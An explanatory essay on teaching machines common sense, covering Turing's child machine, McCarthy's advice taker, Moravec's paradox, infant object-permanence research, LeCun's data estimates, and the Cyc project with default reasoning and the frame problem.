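# Teaching machines common sense: can general intelligence be reached by education and development?

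## What is common sense, and what would it mean to teach it to a machine?

Common sense, in research on artificial intelligence (AI), means the everyday knowledge of objects, people, time and cause that most people share and leave unsaid, together with the ability to apply it. A small question shows how much of it people use without noticing. A woman wants to wash her car, and the car wash is a hundred metres down the road. Should she walk there or drive? Almost anyone answers "drive" at once, and the answer depends on facts that the question leaves out:

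- A car wash cleans cars, and only those that are on the premises.
- Her car is presumably at home with her.
- A parked car stays where it is until somebody moves it.
- Driving takes the car along with the driver, while walking takes only the walker.
- What she wants is a clean car, and her own arrival at the car wash is worth nothing without it.
- The usual reasons for walking a short distance, such as saving fuel, lose their force when the car has to make the trip anyway.

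The list could continue indefinitely. For example, the car has to start and the car wash has to be open. But the fact that decides whether to walk or drive is that the car has to be at the car wash. An unstated fact that decides the right answer is a hidden constraint. Someone who considered only the distance would miss it and recommend walking.

Having everyday knowledge is different from applying it. A program may correctly answer, when asked directly, that a car wash can only clean a car that is there, and still recommend walking to the car wash when nothing in the user's question points to that fact. Somebody can supply a missing fact, but supplying more facts may not help a program that fails to use the ones it has, and may do harm. In *The Universal Robot*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1991) warned that the details of everyday life would overwhelm the reasoning programs of his time,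 since each new fact can interact with all the others.

Those programs were narrow systems, meaning AI systems built or trained for one kind of task. Moravec's example is a medical diagnosis program that may prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle, because it has no model of people, diseases or bicycles. Such a program can be very good at its task, since its designers have decided beforehand which facts can matter. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, called this condition a "bounded informatic situation". In *From Here to Human-Level AI*, he complained that many researchers had settled for it and left people to do the parts of the job that a human-level program would have to do itself.

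Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do, or learn to do, most of the intellectual work that people do. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people in nearly every intellectual field. It is hard to picture AGI without common sense, because most intellectual work relies on unstated facts. But these definitions don't settle whether a narrow system would become general if somebody taught it what everyone knows. Common sense alone would not take a machine beyond ordinary adults, who have plenty of it and are not superintelligent.

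### Turing's child machine

The best-known proposal to teach a machine what people know, instead of programming all of it, is in the last part of *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, by the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950). Earlier in the paper, Turing proposed the imitation game, in which an interrogator puts typed questions to a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He thought the obstacle to building a machine that played well was mainly programming, and that writing the whole program by hand would take a team decades. He therefore considered how an adult mind develops, and named three components: its initial state, say at birth; its education; and other experience that nobody would call education. He suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it.

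Turing hoped that this would be much less work. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and if there is so little mechanism, a programmer might be able to write it. He assumed, as a first approximation, that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a human child. He did not expect the first child machine to be good. The experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, change the design and try again. Turing likened this to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material, changes to it as mutations, and the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. It should be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would fix it.

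McCarthy came to doubt Turing's comparison of a child's brain to a mostly blank notebook. In *The Well-Designed Child*, McCarthy (2007) held that evolution has given babies some innate knowledge of the world, for instance that it contains lasting objects that can move, and that this works better than starting from a blank slate. Turing's plan is compatible with this view, since he left open how much to build in and even considered giving the child machine a complete system of logical inference from the start. But the programmer would have more work to do before any teaching begins.

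The simplest kind of teaching Turing considered was reward and punishment. The designer builds the machine so that a punishment signal makes it less likely to repeat what it just did, and a reward signal makes it more likely to. Turing pointed out that this doesn't require the machine to have feelings. He had already designed a machine on this principle in 1948, which began with an incomplete program. According to *Child machines*, by the philosopher Diane Proudfoot, a "pain" signal cancelled tentative lines of the program and a "pleasure" signal made them permanent. The machine learned so slowly that Turing found the experiment disappointing.

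In his 1950 paper, Turing gives a reason why teaching by reward and punishment has to be slow. If the teacher has no other means of communication, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. Turing imagined a child who has to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess. Ten yes-or-no answers can at best single out one word from about a thousand, so a text of 200 words from such a vocabulary would take about 2,000 signals, even if the pupil guessed as cleverly as possible.

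Turing therefore wanted other, "unemotional" channels through which the teacher could give instructions in a language. Reward and punishment would teach the machine to obey orders in that language. After that, the teacher could rely mostly on orders, and a single order could replace a long series of rewards and punishments. In his example, the machine has logical inference built in. The teacher says, "Do your homework now," and the machine records as an established fact that the teacher said this. It also holds as established that everything the teacher says is true. From these two facts it derives the order itself as established, and because it is built to act on established orders, it starts the homework.

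Turing thought legs and eyes mattered less, because Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from early childhood, had shown that education is possible as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions by some means. Still, he did not rule out giving a machine good sense organs and teaching it English as a child is taught, by having people point at things and name them. Others thought an abstract activity such as chess was a better place to begin. Turing said he did not know which approach was right and that both should be tried.

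Turing named three components of an adult mind but divided the task into only two parts, the child program and its education, leaving out experience other than education. Much of the knowledge needed to answer the car-wash question probably comes from that experience. Children aren't taught in school that parked cars tend to stay put, but they see it or find out something like it from their own toys. A machine that had only lessons would have to get this knowledge in some other way.

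### McCarthy's advice taker

McCarthy's own early proposal, presented in November 1958 at a symposium in Teddington, England, started from language and skipped the stage of reward and punishment. An MIT progress report by McCarthy and Minsky describes the planned program, the advice taker, as a system for instructing a computer in declarative as well as imperative sentences. Programmers give a machine a sequence of imperatives, but people mostly instruct each other by describing the situation and adding only a few words about what they want, leaving the listener to work out the rest.

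McCarthy's definition of common sense in *Programs with Common Sense* (1959) centres on this reliance on the listener. A program has common sense if it works out, unprompted, "a sufficiently wide class of immediate consequences" from what it is told and what it already knows. He wanted programs to learn from experience as well as people do, but he thought a program must be able to be told something before it can learn it. His reason was that interesting behaviours are extremely rare among those a machine could try blindly, and an improvement that takes one sentence to describe may not correspond to any simple change in the machine. A checkers program of the time could adjust the weights it used to judge a position, but McCarthy thought no existing scheme could have discovered an abstract principle of checkers strategy.

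McCarthy's worked example is a trip to the airport. The program starts from premises such as that "I" am at my desk (written "at(I,desk)") and that the desk is at home. It treats "at" as the relation between a place and a larger place that contains it, so it can conclude that I am at home. It also needs general rules about where walking and driving are possible. McCarthy deliberately left out ready-made statements such as that one can drive from home to the airport. A hundred known places make 4,950 pairs, and nobody memorizes a separate sentence for each pair, so giving them all to the machine would, he said, be cheating. After about two dozen steps, the program arrives at the action of walking from the desk to the car.

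The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel was in the audience and thought the idea half-baked. His objections appear in the discussion printed with McCarthy's *Programs with Common Sense*. He asked whether a taxi might be cheaper and whether the traveller could cancel the flight. He also objected that the example never mentions time, although the right action depends on when the plane leaves, how far away the airport is and how fast the car goes. His main objection concerned how a machine with countless millions of facts in its memory would pick out the few that should serve as premises. He did not believe that any program could take an arbitrary problem and divide all the facts in the universe into relevant and irrelevant ones.

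McCarthy replied that he had meant the example as an aid to thinking about the kinds of reasoning involved, not as a practical problem. He granted that a useful model would have to be far more complex. But he held that the small example already contained the conceptual difficulties, and that once somebody solved them, adding complexity would be easy.

Bar-Hillel seems to have been right, at least about the definition. Drawing immediate consequences is only part of applying what one knows, because a large store of facts has far more consequences than anyone needs. A program with the facts about the car wash could deduce that the woman should drive, but it could also deduce that the walk would take a minute or two and save a little fuel, which is true but unhelpful. Common sense includes picking out the fact that matters, and McCarthy's definition omits this.

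### Moravec's paradox

McCarthy began his paper by observing that programs were starting to solve problems that require high intelligence in people, but that no program could yet do some elementary reasoning that nearly anyone can do. Thirty years later, Moravec made a broader version of this observation in a book. Moravec's paradox, as it is now called, is that tasks people find hard, such as chess or intelligence tests, are comparatively easy for computers, while things a one-year-old does without effort, such as seeing and moving about, are very hard for them. Moravec pointed out that in the early 1970s programs did logic and calculus about as well as college freshmen, but the best robot programs needed hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table. By 1991 his university had two computers that played chess at grandmaster level, but the only machine available to move the pieces was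 complicated and unreliable.

Moravec's explanation is evolutionary. Animals have had to see and move to survive for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain have become very good at it. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old, so people do it rather badly and assume that the task itself is hard. Moravec counted common-sense knowledge, like perception and movement, among the skills that look easy because everyone has them.

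How far to trust the paradox is another matter. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued in January 2026, in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, that nobody has ever tested it on a fair sample of tasks. Plenty of tasks are easy for people and computers alike, such as judging how bright an image is, and plenty are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Researchers find neither kind interesting. Leave them out, and what remains will look like a paradox whatever the truth is. Nor did it give much warning of what came next: recognising objects in pictures was a standard example of a hard task until about 2012, when neural networks improved at it abruptly. (A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, and training changes the strengths, or weights, of the connections.)

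This is a strong objection to using the paradox as a forecast, but a weaker one to Moravec's account of what the machines of his time could and could not do. Moravec and Narayanan agree more about common sense than they seem to. Moravec wrote that reasoning is effective only because much older knowledge of the world supports it, and Narayanan suspects that there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning to learn without that support. If they are right, a machine that reasons well on closed problems may still do badly on open ones because it lacks knowledge that nobody thought to give it.

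Newer systems have shown some similar unevenness. According to a summary in heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the International AI Safety Report 2026 found that general-purpose models could excel in complex contexts yet fail at counting objects or reasoning about physical space.

### The routes

Developers did not train the models in that finding the way Turing planned to educate his child machine, though parts of the training resemble his plan. Most of the models are language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text, or assistants built from them. In pretraining, the first phase, a model learns to predict a very large body of data. Fine-tuning then trains it further on a smaller set of examples or feedback. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions or answers, receives scores for them, and becomes more likely to repeat those that scored well. This is close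 to Turing's reward and punishment.

Since Turing's paper, researchers have tried to give machines everyday knowledge, or to make them more general, by six main routes:

- Writing knowledge down. People state everyday facts in a formal language and a program reasons with them, as McCarthy proposed. The best-known attempt is the Cyc project, and one of the obstacles is the frame problem, the difficulty of stating everything that an action leaves unchanged.
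- Raising a machine. A robot, or an agent in a simulated world, starts with little and gains abilities in stages through its own experience, as an infant does. This is the developmental approach, and it takes Turing's comparison with a child most literally.
- Training on a child's data. Researchers record what a young child sees and hears and train a neural network on the recordings. The network gets part of the child's experience, but it cannot reach out and touch anything.
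- Reading text. A language model absorbs what people have written. People seldom bother to write down what everyone knows, so the knowledge has to come from the traces that it leaves in everything else they write.
- Widening a specialist. Developers take a narrow system that is already strong at one task and teach it other things afterwards, at the risk of catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities when a neural network trains on something new.
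- Learning on the job. A system goes on gaining lasting knowledge and skill after its developers have put it to work, without losing what it had before. The name for this is continual learning, and people do it all their lives.

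## How do children learn everyday things?

Babies seem to know some things about objects and people long before anyone can explain anything to them. Finding out what they know is hard, because a four-month-old can't answer questions or reliably reach for a toy. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget noticed that babies under about nine months don't try to lift a cloth after watching someone cover a toy with it. He concluded that young babies lack object permanence, the belief that things go on existing when they are out of sight. But lifting a cloth to get at a toy takes two coordinated actions, and babies of that age are bad at this even if they know the toy is still there.

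Psychologists study what babies know mostly by measuring how long they look at things. In a typical experiment, a baby sees the same event again and again until it gets bored and looks away much sooner, which psychologists call habituation. The baby then sees two new events, one that fits some fact about the world and one that violates it. *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a ball that rolls past the end of a platform and hovers in midair. The experimenter times each look, which typically ends once the baby has turned away for two seconds. If babies look longer at the hovering ball, the researchers infer that they expected it to fall.

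Babies also look longer at anything new, so a careful experimenter makes the expected event at least as new as the unexpected one. In the ball experiment, both test events have a new platform and the same new path for the ball. The only difference is whether the platform reaches far enough to hold the ball up.

### The drawbridge experiment

The classic test of object permanence by this method is the drawbridge experiment, which Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman introduced in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants* (1985). Baillargeon (1987) then tested younger babies in *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*. A baby sat on a parent's lap in front of a cardboard screen that lay flat on a small stage. The screen swung up and over, like a drawbridge, until it lay flat on the far side, and then swung back. Once the baby had habituated to this, a yellow box with a clown's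 face was placed where the rising screen would hide it. In the possible event, the screen stopped at 112 degrees, where it would touch the box. In the impossible event, an experimenter secretly lowered the box out of the way, so the screen could swing through the full 180 degrees. The box was back in place when the screen returned.

The impossible event contained the full swing that the babies had already grown bored with. Those who saw it with the box there looked at it longer all the same. Baillargeon also showed some babies the same two movements with no box, in case they simply liked the full swing better. These are the average looking times:

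| Babies | Full swing | Screen stops early |
|---|---|---|
| 4½ months, with box (12 babies) | 29.2 s | 17.7 s |
| 4½ months, no box (12 babies) | 15.1 s | 16.2 s |
| 3½ to 4 months, with box, quick to habituate (9 babies) | 23.8 s | 14.7 s |
| 3½ to 4 months, with box, slow to habituate (11 babies) | 23.5 s | 27.7 s |

As a group, the younger babies showed no reliable difference. Baillargeon split them into quick and slow habituators only after noticing a pattern in the data, and a split made that way can produce a result by chance. But she repeated the experiment with 24 more babies and a Mr. Potato Head in place of the box, and again only the quick habituators looked longer at the impossible event.

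Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, offered an explanation that does without object permanence. In their model, a baby looks for some general length of time L, plus or minus three effects. S is the effect of a change in how far the screen swings, B the effect of a change in whether there is a block, and P the effect of surprise at something impossible. The model adds each effect where it applies and subtracts it where it doesn't. For a baby habituated to the full swing without a block, this gives:

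- Impossible event (same swing, new block): L − S + B + P
- Possible event (new swing, new block): L + S + B − P

The difference between the two is 2P − 2S. Babies will look longer at the impossible event if it surprises them (P is positive). But they will also look longer if P is zero and they prefer the movement they already know (S is negative). Babies sometimes prefer a familiar sight, for instance when they haven't finished taking it in.

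To separate the two explanations, Bogartz and his coauthors habituated each of 36 babies to one of three events, including the impossible one, and then tested them all on the same four events. The babies' looking times were consistent with preferences for new and familiar sights, and showed no sign of surprise at the impossible event. In a second experiment, with 52 babies, those who had seen the first event only three times were more likely to prefer the familiar swing than those who had seen it seven times. Baillargeon objected that habituating babies to an impossible event would confuse them. Bogartz et al. (2000) replied that she gave no reason why it should, and that it was unclear whether confused babies would look for more or less time.

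Baillargeon's results from babies who saw no box are hard for the critics to explain, because those babies should also have preferred the familiar swing, and they didn't. But a later replication by Sirois and Jackson gave another reason for doubt. *Pupillometric VoE paradigm reveals that 18- but not 10-month-olds spontaneously represent occluded* (Pätzold and Liszkowski, 2020) reports that they reproduced the original effect, but that their babies also looked longer at the full swing whichever swing they had habituated to, and at anything with the box in it. Sirois and Jackson thought the result could not settle whether babies have object permanence.

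Other experiments are harder to explain by familiarity. *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm* (Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon, 2024) describes one without habituation, in which babies of four and a half months looked longer when a hand let go of a box in midair and the box stayed there. In another, a tall toy rabbit passed behind a screen with a window and failed to appear in the window. Babies of five and a half months looked longer at this than at a short rabbit, which would have passed below the window. But if they had first seen two tall rabbits, one on each side of the screen, they looked equally long at both events, apparently because they had worked out that there was a second rabbit. A preference for one display over the other doesn't explain why seeing two rabbits first made a difference.

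Better measures have given mixed results. Dunn and Bremner (2016), in *Investigating looking and social looking measures as an index of infant violation*, found that six-month-olds looked longer both when somebody had secretly switched an object and when the object was merely new. Only social looking distinguished the two, and it was higher after the secret switch. Pätzold and Liszkowski showed babies an empty doorway where a toy either should or shouldn't have been, and measured their pupils, which widen with surprise and mental effort. The pupils of 18-month-olds widened more when the toy should have been there, but those of ten-month-olds did not. Yet babies begin to reach for hidden objects at about eight to ten months, so the pupil test may be missing something at that age that reaching reveals.

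The best evidence for the method as a whole is the meta-analysis by Kunin and colleagues, which combined 76 studies of 1,899 babies between three and twelve months old. On average, the babies looked about two seconds, or a quarter, longer at unexpected events than at expected ones. Correcting for the chance that journals had left out weak results shrank the effect but didn't eliminate it. The effect also wasn't just a preference for new sights. Babies who habituated faster reacted more strongly to new sights but not to unexpected events, while younger babies reacted more strongly than older ones only to unexpected events. These results make it hard to dismiss looking times as noise. They are weaker evidence about the drawbridge in particular, since the meta-analysis includes neither of the original drawbridge studies.

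A baby may expect a hidden toy to still exist but fail to use that expectation when it has to search. Babies who do search still make mistakes after watching somebody move the toy to a second hiding place.

### What might be innate

If babies do expect hidden objects to persist, they might be born with this expectation or learn it very early. Baillargeon said that her results couldn't show which was true. Three-month-old babies already wave their arms in front of things, so they could notice that their hands hide objects and that the objects are still there afterwards.

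Some psychologists think children are born with core knowledge, a small set of expectations about objects, agents, number and place. This theory is the best-known case for innateness. Its main proponent is Elizabeth Spelke, one of the inventors of the drawbridge experiment. In *Précis of What Babies Know* (2023), Spelke describes six systems of core knowledge, each specific to one domain, that work automatically and unconsciously. The neuroscientist Nancy Kanwisher, in an endorsement printed in Spelke's *What Babies Know* (2022), describes them as highly abstract, ancient in evolution and present in all humans.

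The strongest evidence for this view is how early the expectations appear. A baby who can't yet pick things up can hardly have learned about objects by handling them. But by three and a half months it has spent hundreds of hours looking around, which may be enough for a good learner to form these expectations.

Two of the twenty-five commentaries that Spelke answered in *Response to commentaries on What Babies Know* (2024) criticize her from opposite sides. Moore and Lewkowicz (2024), in *How do babies come to know what babies know?*, complain that she assumes the six systems she proposes are innate and so never explains how they develop. Margolis and Laurence (2024), in *Concepts, Core Knowledge, and the Rationalism-Empiricism Debate*, find six innate systems too restrictive. Anyone building Turing's child machine would need the explanation Moore and Lewkowicz ask for, or at least a precise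 description of what to build in.

Evidence for early social knowledge has weakened. In 2007, Hamlin and colleagues reported that babies preferred a character who helped another up a hill to one who got in the way. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, a 2025 study by 37 laboratories, tested 1,018 babies and included 567 of them in the analysis. It found evidence against the preference in this task, though the preference may be weaker than the first study suggested or develop later.

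The psychologist Alison Gopnik puts more weight on what children do with evidence. In *Child's Play* (2015), she argues that they form hypotheses about causes and test them, somewhat as scientists do. Suppose a toy lights up three times out of three when a child puts a red block on it. One hypothesis is that the block always makes it light up, and another is that the toy lights up by itself half the time. Three lights in a row have a probability of 1 under the first hypothesis and 1/8 under the second. If the child found both equally plausible to begin with, the first is now eight times as likely as the second. The child could test them further by taking the block off and watching what happens.

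Gopnik reports experiments in which young children weigh hypotheses against data in this way, and says that preschoolers are sometimes better than adults at thinking of unusual hypotheses. These findings are good evidence about preschoolers, and they are compatible with innate expectations in babies, because a child could start with a few expectations and revise or add to them. Margoni and his coauthors think that surprise prompts babies to revise their picture of the world.

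A third account assumes that less is built into the child. A general learning mechanism tracks which sights and sounds occur together or follow one another, and the child's expectations about objects develop from these patterns. Kunin and her coauthors note that babies clearly can pick up statistical regularities during a single experiment. Gopnik objected in 2015 that purely statistical programs needed gigantic data sets selected by people to recognise a cat, while a baby needs only a few examples. The objection is weaker if the baby's earlier months of looking count as training. The account also implies that a neural network with no built-in knowledge of objects could learn such expectations from video, which researchers have begun to test.

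### What teaching adds

Children can learn from other people instead of finding everything out for themselves. A child can learn to turn a key by imitation before understanding locks, and can learn by testimony (being told things) that a berry is poisonous without eating one. But the child must still interpret what others do and say. When a father holds up a whisk and says "whisk", the child has to work out whether he means that particular object, its shape, its use, or where he found it.

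The psychologists Gergely Csibra and György Gergely proposed that babies come prepared for this problem. According to their theory of natural pedagogy, babies treat eye contact and the sing-song voice that adults use with them as signs that somebody is about to teach them something general. If so, babies are ready from the start to learn from a teacher's messages, a readiness that Turing's machine would have had to acquire through rewards and punishments.

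An experiment by Yoon, Johnson and Csibra in 2008 seemed to support the theory. Nine-month-olds watched a person either address them and point out a new object, or just reach for it. After being addressed, the babies were better at noticing that the object had changed, whereas after seeing the reach, they were better at noticing that it had moved. The theory predicts this, because an object's appearance is a better guide to other objects of its kind than its location is. However, Silverstein, Gliga and colleagues, in *Probing communication-induced memory biases in preverbal infants*, tried twice to replicate the experiment, and neither attempt reproduced the result. Babies' responses to eye contact and a friendly voice also have a simpler possible explanation, which is that these may hold their attention without signalling that they are being taught. Children certainly learn a great deal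 from other people, but the claim that babies are specially tuned to teaching needs better evidence than this.

### How much does a child take in?

A child learns all this from far fewer words than a language model does. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that the child makes up for it with its eyes. LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, compares the data that reach a child by the age of four with the text used to train a typical large language model:

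- The child is awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds. Its optic nerves have about 2 million fibres, each carrying about one byte a second. That makes about 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes.
- The model trains on about 3 × 10¹³ tokens (words or pieces of words) of about three bytes each. That makes about 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes, or 2 × 10¹³ words, which would take a person some 400,000 years to read at nine hours a day.

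LeCun concludes that the child has seen more data than the model, and that human-level AI will need data from the real world. He has a stake in this conclusion because his company, AMI Labs, develops world models. These are internal models that predict how a situation will change, including in response to actions.

LeCun's figures also give an upper limit on how many words a child could hear. If somebody talked to the child through every waking minute at 250 words a minute, the speed he assumes for reading, it would hear 240 million words by its fourth birthday. This is far more than any child hears, but it is only about one eighty-thousandth of the model's total.

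The child's lead in the calculation for vision depends on the round figure of one byte a second for each fibre. At less than about 0.8 bytes, the model would be ahead. It is safer to say that the two amounts are similar, at least by this way of counting.

A more serious problem is that bytes don't measure information. A child who stares at a blank ceiling for an hour takes in 7.2 billion bytes by LeCun's count, as much as 1.6 billion words of text, and learns almost nothing from them. Video is highly redundant because each moment mostly repeats the last, and much of what does change is no use either. In a published conversation, *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun says that most systems for learning from video struggle because they try to predict unpredictable details, which a good learner has to discard. If so, the child must learn to ignore a large part of his 1.1 ×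 10¹⁴ bytes.

Some repetition is useful, though. A child who has seen hundreds of things fall has learned what falling things have in common, which people seldom write down. LeCun's argument is stronger if it rests on this difference between what children see and what text contains, rather than on the total amounts of data.

Children who are blind from birth develop common sense without the optic nerve's 10¹⁴ bytes, so that data can't be necessary for it. Turing made the same point about eyes, citing Helen Keller. But blind children still hear, touch things and move about. They can drop a toy, feel for it on the floor and find that it is still there. Their case counts against LeCun's emphasis on vision much more than against his view that text alone isn't enough.

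## Can everyday knowledge be written down for a machine?

A child needs years to learn what every adult knows. If adults could write this knowledge down once, every machine could have a copy. The American computer scientist Douglas Lenat began the largest attempt to do this in 1984 and led it until he died in 2023. He called the project Cyc, from "encyclopedia".

Lenat came to the idea through two of his earlier programs. AM searched for interesting mathematical concepts by following about 250 rules of thumb, and it rediscovered the prime numbers. EURISKO could also invent new rules of thumb. It helped Lenat design the fleets that won a space-battle tournament in 1981 and 1982, though he gave himself 60% of the credit for the win. *Cyc*, Liu's long and critical history of the project, reports that both programs made discoveries quickly and then ran out of them. Lenat concluded that people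 don't run out because they can draw analogies from a huge stock of everyday knowledge. He thought the expert systems of the 1980s, which applied rules collected from specialists, also lacked this knowledge.

### Lenat's plan

Cyc was to develop in three stages. First, people would enter knowledge by hand until the program knew enough to understand ordinary text, a stage Lenat compared to priming a pump. Cyc would then learn by reading and talking with people. Once it had caught up with human knowledge, it would make discoveries by running its own experiments.

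He expected learning to get easier as Cyc's knowledge base grew, because people usually learn something new by comparing it to something similar they already know and noting the differences. A child who asks whether a Volkswagen will grow up to be a big car is comparing cars to living things and missing a difference. If Cyc's knowledge base included the fact that medicine is in some ways like warfare, and a rule about sending infiltrators to weaken an enemy from within, Cyc could suggest a matching medical rule and fill in most of it.

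In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) planned to start by encoding a one-volume encyclopedia of about 30,000 articles, most of them a paragraph long. They assumed that one person could encode a paragraph a day, which comes to 150 person-years at 200 working days a year. Each article they added in 1985 required dozens of new common-sense concepts, but they guessed that after a few thousand articles they would need only about one new concept for every ten articles.

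They soon found that the encyclopedia was most useful for showing what it left out. One example is "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." A reader assumes that Wellington was still alive and that he heard the news. To infer this, a program needs to know that people live for a single unbroken stretch of time, that they react only to events they know about, and that news of famous people travels, especially to their old enemies. Lenat (1995) gives more examples of what no encyclopedia would print, such as that you have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter but half a table is not a table.

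### What Lenat forecast and what happened

In 1983, Lenat expected the work to take twenty years and tens of millions of dollars, according to a profile quoted in Afflictor's *It Was Just Barely Doable*. He reported in *CYC* that his team had spent 100 person-years on it by 1995. Liu, who collected the later forecasts and figures, estimates that Cyc had taken about $200 million and 2,000 person-years by the early 2020s.

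| Year | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | At about 10 million facts, in 1994 or 1995, Cyc will learn more easily by reading than by hand entry | About 1 million hand-written axioms in 1995 |
| 1995 | Cyc will start to learn by reading and discovery within ten years | In 2006, about half the statements that one Cyc system translated from English were correct |
| 2001 | With the public's help, 10 million assertions in 2002 and 100 million by 2007, as many as a typical person knows | About 15 million in 2015 and 30 million in 2022 |

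The 1991 forecast was wrong about both the date and how Cyc would learn. Cyc passed 10 million assertions some time before 2015, but it did not begin to learn mainly by reading. In 2023, Lenat still described a process in which people checked every axiom by hand before it was added.

Without the reading stage, hand entry had no chance of reaching 100 million rules. Lenat's team once estimated that each rule took about 80 minutes to write and test. At that rate, 100 million rules would take roughly 67,000 person-years. Liu found that the cost of an assertion fell from about $5 before 2010 to about 70 cents after 2015. This might be because the knowledge already entered had begun to help the system acquire more, or because the later assertions were mostly business rules that customers had already written down.

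The number of assertions in a knowledge base is a poor measure of how much knowledge it contains. Ten thousand groups of animals and plants form about 50 million pairs. Someone could enter a separate statement for each unrelated pair, such as "no mouse is a moose", or enter one rule that two groups have no members in common unless one is known to include the other. The knowledge base with the rule would be far smaller and support the same conclusions.

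### A small example

Interviewed on the Lex Fridman Podcast, in *Douglas Lenat*, Lenat separated the question of how a machine can use knowledge at all from the question of how it can do so quickly enough. His answer to the question of how it can be done at all was predicate logic, a formal language in which a mechanical procedure can derive the conclusions that a person would draw. Here is a tiny knowledge base about the woman with the dirty car:

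- Drives(x, c, p) → At(c, p). If someone drives a car to a place, the car is then at that place.
- At(c, CarWash) → CanWash(c). If a car is at the car wash, its owner can have it washed.
- Drives(Woman, HerCar, CarWash). The woman drives her car to the car wash.

The program applies the rule about driving to the woman's trip and derives At(HerCar, CarWash). It then combines this with the rule about the car wash to derive CanWash(HerCar).

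Now suppose the car wash is closed, and the program also has a rule that nobody can have a car washed at a closed car wash. It can then prove both that she can have the car washed and that she can't. In standard logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, so the program could go on to prove anything, including false statements that have nothing to do with car washes.

Adding "unless it is closed" to the rule solves only this case, and nobody can list every exception. The water might be off, or the car might be too tall. In *Can (Should) We Incorporate Common Sense Into AI/ML Solutions?*, Stankovic (2026) gives similar exceptions to the rule that a dropped object quickly falls to the ground. The person dropping it might be lying down, scuba diving or in space, or the object might be a feather on a windy day.

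**Default reasoning** avoids the need to list every exception to a rule. The program accepts a default rule's conclusion unless it has a good enough reason not to. In standard logic, a new premise never removes an old conclusion, but a default conclusion can be withdrawn. Cyc's language lets its authors mark an assertion as true without exception, true by default, false by default or false without exception. If the rule about having cars washed is a default, the program first concludes that the woman can have her car washed, then withdraws that conclusion when it learns that the car wash is closed. When there are arguments for and against a conclusion, Cyc compares them.

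Some statements conflict only because they belong to different contexts. Suppose a child uses a wooden block as a car and a shoebox as a car wash. In the game, the car is at the car wash, while the family's real car is in the drive. Cyc handles this with **microtheories**, which are separate contexts with their own assumptions. The game and the real world can each have their own facts about "the car", and both can inherit general knowledge, such as that nothing is in two places at once, from a broader microtheory. Microtheories also let Cyc represent different times, or the beliefs of different religions, without contradiction.

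Microtheories make it harder to write knowledge down, because somebody has to decide where each assertion belongs. By 2010, Cyc had more than 20,000 microtheories, some of them 50 levels down in the hierarchy. Researchers who studied Cyc reported that even a trained specialist could easily take several minutes to choose the right microtheory for a simple statement.

### The frame problem

Suppose the woman walks to the car wash instead. The program has a rule that someone who walks to a place is then at that place, so it concludes that she is at the car wash. It also has a record that her car was at home before she left, and it has to work out where the car is now.

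If someone leaves a car at home and goes for a walk, any person would say that the car is still at home. A program can't conclude this if its rules describe only what an action changes. McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named this the frame problem in 1969. The programmer could add a rule that walking doesn't move cars, but the program would also need rules that walking doesn't repaint, clean or sell the car, or move the house. With 100 kinds of action and 1,000 kinds of fact, it could need up to 100,000 rules, nearly all stating that an action leaves a fact unchanged.

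Default reasoning offers a single rule that facts stay as they are unless something changes them. In 1987, Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott showed that this rule is hard to express in logic. Their example involved a loaded gun, but the same problem arises with a car battery. At nine o'clock, the battery is charged and the engine is off. The driver waits an hour and turns the key, which starts the engine if the battery is charged. The engine should start, but a program that prefers as few changes as possible can't choose between two outcomes, because each involves one change. In one, the battery stays charged and the engine starts. In the other, the battery goes flat for no reason during the hour and the engine stays off. Later systems of logic avoid this problem by allowing a change only where something causes it.

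Logicians have good answers to the frame problem in small, fully described examples. It is harder to find a better rule that answers Bar-Hillel's old objection to McCarthy, that a program with millions of facts must find the few that matter. Cyc's developers responded by adding specialised reasoning programs, each fast at one kind of inference, and went from two in 1986 to more than 1,100. They turned off the most general reasoner in 2010 because Cyc ran faster without it. These changes make Cyc usable, but it can now miss conclusions that follow from the facts it stores. Relying on so many specialised programs is also hard to reconcile with Lenat's view that intelligence needs a great deal of knowledge and no sophisticated control mechanism.

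### Cheaper collections

Other researchers gave up most of the logic and collected plain sentences. Open Mind Common Sense, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked volunteers on the web to type in things that everyone knows. By 2004, about 14,000 people had contributed some 700,000 sentences. The project's researchers turned these into ConceptNet, a network of words and phrases joined by labelled links, such as a "UsedFor" link from "knife" to "cutting". ConceptNet later absorbed dictionaries and other collections, including part of Cyc, and the 2017 version had about 21 million links.

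Links like this are easy to write, but a program that follows one after another can soon reach a false conclusion, because ConceptNet has nothing like Cyc's system of exceptions and contexts. For example, the program can go from "penguin" to "bird" and from "bird" to "flying", and conclude that penguins fly.

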